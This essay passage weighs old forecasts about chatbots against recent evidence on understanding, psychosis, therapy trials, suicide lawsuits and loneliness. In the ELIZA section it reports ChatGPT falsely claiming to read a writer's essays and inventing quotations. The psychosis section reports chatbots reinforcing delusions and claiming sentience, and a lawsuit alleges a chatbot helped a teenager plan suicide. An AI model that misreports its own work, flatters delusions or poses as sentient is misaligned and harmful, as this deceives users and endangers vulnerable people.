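Anyone who thought ELIZA understood them was wrong, and Weizenbaum could prove it by showing them the script. No similar proof exists that an LLM doesn't understand its users, and philosophers disagree about what would count as one.

Many of the sceptics start from a theory of language. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) describe an influential tradition in which words mean something only if somebody intends to communicate with them. On that view, if chatbots have no such intentions, their output only looks like language. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that crediting LLMs with agency or sentience is a category mistake. On Fenoglio's view, asserting something means taking responsibility for it in front of people who can challenge you and hold you to it. Only the human in a conversation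 with a chatbot does this, and making the model more capable would not change that.

No future experiment could refute the sceptic's position, but that also means no experiment supports it. Fenoglio discusses an experiment in which the researcher Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a running model and tested whether this affected the model's reports about its own state. Lindsey found that the model had a limited and very unreliable ability to detect such changes. Fenoglio replies that this shows only a causal link between a model's internal states and its reports, and that accountability is a separate matter. That may be right, but users who say "Claude understood my question" are rarely making a claim about accountability.

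On the other side, Cappelen and Dever start from the common intuition that a chatbot's sentences mean what they appear to mean, and conclude that theories of language built around human minds need rethinking. Stone and Stojnić reach a similar conclusion about the sentences but assume far less. They argue that if Claude prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its usual meaning and is true whether or not Claude has a mind, and that a user who relies on it has made no error.

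Weizenbaum's standard for understanding in 1967 was surprisingly generous. He held that nobody ever understands another person completely, so understanding has to mean understanding well enough for some purpose. He claimed that some of his newer programs "understood what they were being told". One could work out the surface area of a ball after checking with the user that a ball was a sphere. By that standard, an LLM that finds the mistake in someone's code has understood the code. Meeting the standard doesn't show that a program is conscious, so someone can consistently believe that Claude understands a great deal and feels nothing.

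Some beliefs about LLMs are still plainly false. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, an exchange that Stone and Stojnić analyse at length. ChatGPT praised essays it had not opened. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word", and quoted lines she had not written, which she could check against her own essays. Anybody who believed ChatGPT made the same kind of error as ELIZA's users, but the error came from ChatGPT's false claim, whereas ELIZA's users had to imagine an attentive reader for themselves.

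Weizenbaum was right that ordinary people, including well-informed ones, readily credit programs with minds. The share who do so ranges from about a fifth to well over half, depending on what a survey counts. It is much less clear whether their thinking is "delusional". The word fits people who credited ELIZA with a mind, and it fits people who believe a chatbot's false account of what it has done, but surveys about consciousness count people who take one side of an open question. Weizenbaum also attributed the belief to short exposure to a simple program, while the recent evidence better fits long exposure to a complex one.

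### Psychosis among chatbot users

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually through delusions, hallucinations or badly disordered thinking. It can accompany mania, a period of abnormally high energy, little sleep and often grandiose ideas. In the October 2025 report that included its attachment figures, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people a week, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The warning about detectors for rare conditions applies here too, so the true number could be very different.

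Doctors have described individual cases in much more detail. One report, *You're Not Crazy*, concerns a 26-year-old woman, "Ms. A", who had no history of psychosis and became convinced she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. The chatbot told her, "You're at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions disappeared completely with antipsychotic medication.

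The chatbot was only one possible cause of Ms. A's psychosis. She had also been short of sleep and was taking an antidepressant and methylphenidate, a stimulant that can occasionally cause psychosis. After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped her antipsychotic and restarted both drugs, and she went back to using ChatGPT. Three months later the psychosis returned. Doctors often test whether a drug caused a reaction by withdrawing it and then giving it again, and this was an accidental version of that test. But several things changed together each time, so nobody can say which of them mattered.

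Larger collections of cases show how chatbots respond once delusions have begun. Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbot use had harmed them. Chatbots frequently reinforced these users' delusions, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*. In about a fifth of their messages, the chatbots presented themselves as sentient. A belief that the chatbot is conscious can become part of a clinical delusion, so both senses of Weizenbaum's sentence can apply to the same case. The researchers recruited many of the 19 through a support group for people with such experiences, so the logs can't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

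Olsen and colleagues (2026), in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients with Mental Illness*, looked for harm in a less selected group. They searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region of Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, often by strengthening delusions. That is fewer than one in a thousand, but the search could find only patients whose doctors had mentioned chatbots in their records.

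Researchers have also tested how chatbots respond to delusions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung and colleagues, 2025) put eight models through 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusion gradually developed. Each reply was scored from 0 for challenging the delusion to 2 for amplifying it, and the average was 0.91. The models offered safety advice in only about a third of the turns that called for it. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) ran 369 therapy sessions between six AI agents and simulated patients with alcohol problems, and found that some agents validated the patients' delusions. Developers have changed their models since 2025, partly in response to such findings, so the exact scores may no longer hold. The tests show that chatbots have gone along with delusions, which is a reason to expect harm,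 but they can't measure that harm because the users were simulated.

### What would show that chatbots cause psychosis

People develop psychosis without chatbots, and many of them now own a phone with ChatGPT on it. Pooled studies from before ChatGPT put the rate of new psychotic disorders at about 27 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's users fell ill at that rate, and the chatbot had no effect at all, the expected number of new cases among them would be:

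800,000,000 × 27 ÷ 100,000 = 216,000 a year, or about 4,000 a week.

Some of these people would be talking to ChatGPT as they became ill, and some would build their delusions around it, as earlier patients did with radio and television. Journalists could therefore find hundreds of distressing cases even if chatbots were harmless. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is also clearly not so high that only chatbots could explain it. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, which would be some 2.7 million people among 800 million users. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because most of those people would show no signs of it to ChatGPT in a given week.

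The evidence lacks a comparison group. Researchers would need to follow people who use chatbots heavily and others who rarely do, matched for age, psychiatric and family history, drug use and sleep, and count new episodes in each group. They would have to measure chatbot use before any symptoms began, because someone entering a manic episode sleeps less and may write all night. Heavy use would then be an early sign of the illness but look like its cause. The groups would also have to be very large, because a chatbot that doubled the risk would raise the number of new cases in a year only from 27 to 54 per 100,000 people.

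Companies could get evidence sooner by studying changes to their own products. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, then withdrew it within days. If signs of psychosis among existing users rose after the update and fell after the withdrawal, differences in who chooses to use ChatGPT would not easily explain the pattern. A few days may be too short for new delusions to form, so a rollout that reached some users weeks before others would be a better test.

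The evidence so far best supports the view that chatbots have strengthened delusions in some people who already had them or were close to having them. *The Rise of “AI Psychosis”*, by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, suggests that a chatbot's agreeableness could have this effect, and the logs and scripted tests fit that explanation. It is still unknown whether chatbots make anyone ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

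Weizenbaum was not predicting psychosis, so none of this should count for or against him. If his sentence had been a clinical forecast, the known cases would fit it badly. The 19 people's chat logs averaged more than 20,000 messages each, counting both sides, which is not an "extremely short" exposure. The programs were not simple, and Østergaard's warning about people already at risk describes cases like Ms. A's better than "quite normal people" does.

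## The dispute between Weizenbaum and Colby over computer therapists

Weizenbaum was shocked that some psychiatrists saw DOCTOR as a treatment. The most determined was Kenneth Colby, who, according to Shrager, had turned to computers to try to understand neurotic behaviour. The two became friends in California before Weizenbaum moved to MIT. By 1966 each had a program that imitated a therapist, but they disagreed completely about whether patients should ever use one.

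### Colby's proposal

Colby had worked in a large state mental hospital where, according to 99% Invisible, patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month. In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) proposed getting around the shortage of therapists by letting many patients type to one shared computer at the same time. Ronnie Stangler MD's *Can A.I. Treat Mental Illness* (2023) quotes their estimate that such a system could handle "several hundred patients an hour". They wrote that the human therapist "would not be replaced" but would help design and run the system, and so reach far more people. They added that their program was not yet ready for clinical use.

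The early results were discouraging. *An investigation of computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy in the treatment of depression* (Selmi, Klein and colleagues, 1982) reports that almost everyone who tried the programs felt annoyed or frustrated, because the computer often failed to answer pertinent questions. This is hard to reconcile with Weizenbaum's accounts of people becoming absorbed in DOCTOR within minutes. Perhaps he remembered the most striking reactions and Colby's team reported the usual ones.

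Colby also had an answer to the charge that a computer therapist would be inhuman. He argued in 1967 that herding thousands of patients into understaffed hospitals was already dehumanising, and that computers might give some of them back the individual attention they had lost. He was comparing the computer with the very little attention that patients in those hospitals actually got.

### Weizenbaum's reply

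Weizenbaum's main objection, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, was moral. He put computer therapy among the projects nobody should undertake, because it would substitute a machine for a human function that involves respect, understanding and love. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with what computers can or cannot be made to do". This report does not score his moral claims, including this one.

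Weizenbaum also made forecasts, most clearly in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976). McCarthy had asked what could be wrong with machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders but does terrible harm. He feared that a computer therapist would necessarily lead the patient to see himself "as a mere object", and he could not see how it would cure anyone "in any reasonable sense of the word". In the book, he added a forecast about therapists, asking what a psychiatrist who sees himself as "an information processor following rules" can think of his patient.

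Weizenbaum's forecast about healing would be wrong if patients who used a machine recovered about as well as patients who saw a person, and stayed well. But he asked for a "sufficiently encompassing" meaning of "cure", which makes the forecast harder to disprove. Researchers can measure a cure in the narrow sense of fewer symptoms, but a broader one also requires the patient to end up with a healthy idea of what a person is, which hardly any trial has tried to measure.

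### Whether patients get better

A trial published in 1990 cast doubt on the narrow reading. Selmi and colleagues had written a program called MORTON that taught depressed people to notice and correct distorted negative thoughts, the core of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). It could not interpret long typed answers, so it relied on multiple-choice questions, short case stories and homework. In the trial, patients who used the computer improved about as much as those who saw a therapist, and both groups improved more than people on a waiting list. The trial had only 36 patients, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the therapist.

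The best-known trial of a chatbot built on an LLM tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College fine-tuned on therapy dialogues written by experts. The trial enrolled 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use the app and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could then use it as they wished for another four.

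Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms of depression fell by 51 per cent on average. That figure takes no account of the waiting list, where people got better as well. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review, gives the average drop in both groups on a standard depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27:

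| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

By the eighth week, people on the waiting list had improved more than half as much as the Therabot group. The difference was still worthwhile, and the gains for anxiety and eating concerns were also substantial. But everyone knew who had the app, the volunteers were unusually well educated and probably well disposed towards AI, and the researchers followed them for only eight weeks. The senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, compared the results to "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but no group in the trial saw a human therapist.

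Later evidence is less favourable. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a November 2026 analysis that pooled 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. Depression fell by 0.21 standard deviations more with a chatbot than without one. Scores in the Therabot trial had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so on that questionnaire the average benefit would be:

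0.21 × 6 ≈ 1.3 points, against 3.5 for Therabot.

A stricter calculation could not rule out zero benefit. The effect on anxiety was too small to distinguish from chance, and 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias. Another pooled analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found a larger effect on depression, 0.40, but again no effect on anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* put the effect on depression at 0.46, but the range of uncertainty includes zero.

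Individual trials in 2026 had mixed results. *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (ReachMD, 2026) reports that distressed university students who used a chatbot for twelve weeks were less anxious afterward than those who attended group therapy in person for the same period. This result is direct evidence against Weizenbaum's view, though he had in mind one-to-one understanding rather than group therapy. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that new and expectant mothers who had access to a chatbot for a year were no less anxious or depressed than those who did not.

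It is also unclear why chatbots help when they do. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to use a purpose-built therapy chatbot, use ordinary ChatGPT, or only fill in questionnaires. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with the questionnaires alone, and the difference between the two was too small for a trial of that size to distinguish from chance.

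*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* includes two trials that compared MYLO, a problem-solving program, with a version of ELIZA. Neither depression nor anxiety improved reliably more with MYLO. In the larger trial, which Bird and colleagues published in 2018, students felt less distressed after using either program, but there was no untreated group, so they might have felt better anyway. Still, if therapy worked only through being understood, a program that understands nothing should have done clearly worse than one designed to help.

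Weizenbaum thought that a machine could not supply empathy. But when researchers scored an LLM's therapy sessions on a scale meant for human therapists, it did well on empathy and poorly at fitting CBT techniques to the individual (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*). The scale measures only whether the words sound empathetic, but raters judge human therapists by their words too.

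### What chatbots tell people in crisis

Colby expected a therapist to stay involved, and staff did stay involved in the Therabot trial. They read every reply after the program had sent it, and they contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by a clinical team. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

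Most people who confide in a chatbot have no such team. Steenstra and colleagues cite estimates that 13 to 17 million American adults and 5.4 million young people used general-purpose LLMs for their mental health in 2025. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that none of these models "was built for mental health".

McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, asked 13 clinicians to grade 30 questions about suicide by how dangerous a direct answer would be, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the most dangerous questions, but all three models were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. Each question was asked on its own, with no earlier conversation, which is the easiest kind of case to handle.

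Steenstra and colleagues tested six chatbots in longer exchanges, using simulated patients whose hopelessness rose or fell with what the chatbot told them. In a crisis, a chatbot was supposed to assess the danger, calm the patient, recommend emergency services and ask for a human to step in. Some of the chatbots failed to calm patients at risk of suicide. The researchers argue that harm in therapy usually builds up over many exchanges, so a test of single replies will miss much of it.

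Newer models do better on the developers' own tests. In its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations, OpenAI wrote that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 per cent of a set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower, though it is unknown by how much. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers that listed 22 kinds of harm from mental health chatbots but could not establish how often even the best-known problems occur.

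### The suits over suicides

Several families have blamed a chatbot for a relative's death. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the chatbot was to blame. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

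Both accounts of the Raine case could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still write something dangerous an hour later. Saved conversations can establish what the chatbot wrote, but they are much weaker evidence that the person would otherwise have lived, because people who are already suicidal also talk to chatbots. Whether the company is legally at fault is a separate question that depends partly on what it knew and what precautions it took.

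State governments have since sued OpenAI too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users. The states' central claim is about what OpenAI told the public, so a ruling in their favour would not necessarily establish that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

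Neither Colby nor Weizenbaum forecast this kind of harm. Weizenbaum worried about how a successful computer therapist would affect people's idea of themselves, and said little about one that gave a desperate person bad advice.

### Two state laws

Illinois came close to adopting Weizenbaum's position in August 2025, when its governor signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act forbids companies from offering therapy through AI, however well the software works, unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

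Colby might have preferred Utah's law, also from 2025. It allows mental health chatbots but requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and largely forbids them to sell what users disclose. Both laws are aimed at products that offer mental health care, so people in Illinois can still talk to ChatGPT about personal problems such as a failing marriage. Far more people do that than use a dedicated therapy app.

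### The score

| Forecast | Did it happen? | For the reason given? |
|---|---|---|
| Colby: one system could treat very many patients at once | Yes for access. The benefit is small and uncertain | Partly. Therapists are still scarce, but chatbots are also private and always available |
| Colby: therapists would run the system | Rarely. Most users have no therapist involved | No. Technology companies built the popular systems for other purposes |
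| Weizenbaum: machine therapy would not cure | Probably wrong about symptoms of depression, open on his broader meaning | Doubtful. Programs with little or no understanding have sometimes helped |
| Weizenbaum: patients would see themselves as objects | Unknown | Unknown |
| Weizenbaum: therapists would see their work as rule-following | To some extent | Only partly. Treatment manuals encouraged it too |

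The evidence favors Colby, but only narrowly, on the question that mattered most to him, whether a machine could help a depressed person. He was thinking of hospital patients, some of them very ill, while most of the trials recruited volunteers with milder problems. He also wrongly expected psychiatrists to be in charge, each supervising hundreds of patients. Instead, millions of people consult a consumer product without telling any doctor.

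The evidence on how therapists see their work comes from Colby's side of the argument. Selmi and colleagues described mental health care in 1982 as "pretechnological" because a skilled craftsman still did the whole job. They said technology raises output by replacing craftsmen with less skilled workers who have better tools, a view that would have alarmed Weizenbaum. But they chose CBT for their program because its steps were already well defined, and they followed a manual written for human therapists. Part of the profession was therefore moving towards rules even without computers, and one group's language can't show what most therapists thought of their patients.

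### Whether the objection survives if patients improve

No improvement in computer therapy could refute Weizenbaum's moral objection, but his comparison with lobotomy is easier to test against evidence. People turned against lobotomy because they could see what it did to patients, many of whom became passive and emotionally flat. If computer therapy does a similar hidden harm, it should show up in patients' lives, and researchers could look for it by asking patients before and after treatment how they think of themselves and other people. The Therabot team measured symptoms, satisfaction and the patients' sense of working together with the program, which users rated about as highly as patients rate it with human therapists. This is evidence against the idea that patients feel processed, though someone can feel well treated and still come away with a poorer idea of what people are.

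Much of the disagreement depends on what a computer therapist replaces. A trial that compares one with a waiting list suits Colby's question, because his patients were getting almost no treatment. Jacobson makes the same case today, noting that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. To object on these patients' behalf, Weizenbaum would have to hold that they are better off untreated, and he doesn't address that choice in his reply to McCarthy. His objection is much stronger when a hospital or insurer could provide a human therapist but offers a chatbot because it is cheaper. A waiting-list trial can't help judge that decision, because it doesn't compare the chatbot with a human therapist.

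Colby also takes the shortage of therapists as given. A health service with a cheap chatbot has less reason to train and hire therapists, so a program that helps today's patients could leave later ones with less chance of ever seeing a person. This could happen even if every patient in every trial improved. To detect it, researchers would have to track therapist numbers and waiting times across whole health systems before and after they adopted chatbots, and compare them with systems that had not adopted them.

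## Turkle's warning that machine company would replace human company

Weizenbaum and Colby disagreed about a professional relationship that takes up perhaps an hour of a patient's week, while Sherry Turkle's warning was about personal relationships in everyday life. She came to argue that people would accept a machine's imitation of friendship and love, find it easier than human company, and in time expect less of each other.

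### Three books

Turkle was more curious than alarmed in *The Second Self* (1984). She called computers "evocative objects", things that prompt people to think about themselves, and described children arguing about whether an electronic game that seemed to cheat was alive. But she also called the computer "a companion without emotional demands", which let people interact without feeling vulnerable to anyone. At the time, people found this company in programming and games.

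This warning had become Turkle's main argument by *Alone Together* (2011). She had spent years watching children and elderly people with robotic pets and dolls, and she thought people had become "lonely but fearful of intimacy". She wrote that sociable robots and digital connections "may offer the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship". Much of the book was about phones and social media, which let people text when they might have talked.

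Turkle's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) applies the argument to chatbots. She writes on the book's website that social media came for people's attention, while AI comes for "our capacity for attachment". According to the publisher Hachette's page for the book, she argues that the more people ask machines to care for them, the less they expect from one another.

Turkle's case is partly moral. Gleick quotes her view that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception", an objection that would stand even if chatbots made everyone happier. She also predicts that people who talk to machines will see less of other people and settle for less from them. That prediction would be wrong if regular users saw their friends and families as much as they would have without a chatbot, and wanted as much from them. The mourning over Replika and GPT-4o shows that some people accept simulated care, but whether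 it replaces human care remains to be tested.

### What interviews can show

Turkle still works much as she did in the 1970s, talking to people at length and watching them use computers. For her latest book, she spoke to people who use chatbots as confidants, therapists, carers and lovers.

Interviewing people, as Turkle did, is a good way to find out what a machine means to them. Nobody writing a questionnaire in 1980 would have asked whether a toy was cheating. Her interviews also let her notice the appeal of undemanding company decades before anyone could measure its effects.

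Interviews are much weaker evidence of how common something is or what caused it. A man who says his chatbot has replaced his friends may have lost the friends first. Someone who tried a chatbot companion for a week and got bored is unlikely to appear in a study of people with chatbot lovers. Kitson (2026), in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, reports that Turkle interviewed parents whose children were convinced that a person was inside the phone. Turkle concludes that AI is affecting how children learn to tell people from objects. But in her 1984 book she had already described children arguing about whether toys were alive, so these reports can't show that the confusion has become more common.

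### The rival forecast

Technology companies make the opposite prediction. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks AI friends can give company to people who feel alone more often than they would like. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* describes such products as implicitly promising to relieve loneliness and to train people for real relationships.

Psychologists call a version of the second promise the "secure base". A toddler explores a room more boldly when a parent is sitting in it, and a companion chatbot might likewise give a shy person the confidence to approach others. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews this idea and finds the evidence for it tentative. In one six-week study, students who had a chatbot felt less lonely and more connected to their university than students who did not.

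*Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a more direct test, an experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn and her colleagues. They asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and half talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Here a chatbot led to more human contact, though participants were using it to rehearse and not for company.

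### Why lonely users prove little

Surveys often find that heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier than other people. That would be true even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness, as long as lonely people were more likely to try them.

Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely. Forty per cent of them start using a companion chatbot, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else, and the chatbot doesn't change how lonely anyone feels.

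| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Non-users | 120 | 720 | 14% |

Users are more than three times as likely to be lonely as non-users, though the chatbot has had no effect. If it then cured 20 of the 80 lonely users of their loneliness, the share of users who are lonely would fall to 60 in 160, or 38 per cent. That is still far above the 14 per cent among non-users, so a survey would make a helpful product look harmful.

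Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers see which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, the effect seemed to run both ways. People who felt more isolated later used chatbots more for company, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more for company, but chatbot use did not predict a later decline in connection. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Something else could also have caused both changes. For example, someone going through a slow divorce might turn to a chatbot in March and feel most isolated in July.

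### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Random assignment deals with this problem, but only for what researchers assign. In OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked the 981 participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

They randomised how ChatGPT communicated and what participants discussed with it. ChatGPT used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. Some participants got a daily prompt about their personal lives, some got an impersonal one, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. These combinations made nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as struggling to cut down.

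The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, except among heavy users, and that personal conversations seemed to make people slightly lonelier. These effects disappeared when the researchers revised their analysis, leaving only a correlation between heavier use and more loneliness, more dependence on ChatGPT and less socialising.

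That correlation is the trial's best-known result, but the researchers randomised only how people would talk to ChatGPT, and participants chose how long to spend on it. Adjusting for how lonely each person was at the start would not fully solve this problem, because a breakup in the second week could make a participant both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month, which would fit Zuckerberg's view, and socialised slightly less, which would fit Turkle's. But every group used a chatbot, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT caused either change.

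### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for the companies' forecast, from several experiments. In one, a short conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as a conversation with a person did, and more than watching videos. In another, participants talked to a companion every day for a week. Their loneliness fell after each session, and on most days they ended up less lonely than a control group. But the control group also became less lonely over the week, probably because they were answering the same questions every day, so the lasting benefit was smaller than the drop in the chatbot users' loneliness scores.

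The relief from talking to a chatbot doesn't seem to build up. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial at the university with 296 first-semester students. The researchers randomly assigned each student a daily task: texting another first-year student, chatting with an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. The chatbot worked no better than the journal, and only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

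These results are compatible because De Freitas and colleagues mostly measured how people felt right after a conversation, while the Canadian team measured how they felt after two weeks. A student who texts a classmate may also gain someone to sit with at lunch. Dunn, who worked on the Canadian trial, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else.

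Two other trials found no harm to people's social lives. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for 21 days, and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted an LLM's internal workings to produce five versions, from cold and formal to extremely warm. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

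The results of Kirk and colleagues fit Turkle's description of the attraction well. At first, participants found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the people with warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having AI companions in future. About 23 per cent of all participants came to want their AI more while liking it less. None of this improved or damaged participants' social health, a measure that combined loneliness with contact with friends and family. The trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it can't show what a month with no chatbot would have done.

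### A year with Character.AI

A few weeks may be too short for friendships to lapse. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship and confiding in them a year later. Those most involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

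The researchers read this as support for displacement. But they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. Someone who never had many friends nearby would produce the same pattern. Chatbot use also accounted for only roughly 2 to 3 per cent of the differences in how much time people spent with others. The 63 per cent who did not return differed from those who did, since heavier users and happier people were both more likely to drop out. The finding is a reason to look for displacement among companion users, but it falls well short of demonstrating it.

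### Giving up AI for two weeks

The strongest evidence for Turkle comes from people who were mostly not looking for company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 to stop for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 per cent of participants, and relationships and personal reflection made up only about 3 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected.

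People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who gave it up for less time, by 0.10 standard deviations. If the groups had started out equally lonely, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the other group about 53 times in 100, against 50 if the longer break made no difference. The two-week group also had more in-person contact and felt better supported. In daily reports, the gap in social contact widened over the two weeks, with no detectable change in working hours. The difference in loneliness was still there in a follow-up survey two weeks later.

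Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Such exchanges are easy to overlook because people don't usually think of them as socialising. But only about 8 per cent of the written answers mentioned turning to people in this way, and about 9 per cent mentioned more free time or less time on devices. Giving up any absorbing website might have had some of the same effect, since people who gave up social media in earlier experiments also spent more time with others.

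The trial has other weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up and reported their own loneliness, so some may have noticed improvements because they expected them. About a quarter of the one-day group did not finish, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. Even so, this trial is the closest match to Turkle's question, because it is the only one of these trials that took AI away from established users.

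### Whether people expect less of each other

Hardly anyone has tested the last part of Turkle's claim. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ibrahim and colleagues whose title states that sycophantic AI "makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time". That is close to Turkle's prediction, but she predicted that people would want less from each other, which is different from finding each other tiring.

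Dunn's experiment on difficult conversations suggests otherwise. Participants who had practised with an always supportive AI rated the real conversation no differently, though it might have been expected to disappoint them by comparison. However, they had practised for only one occasion, and Turkle is worried about the effects of years of undemanding company.

### Who gains and who loses

Studies disagree most about people who are already lonely, the group that matters most. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. But *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did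 not, especially if they had few human ties. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and well-being was also most favourable among lonely people.

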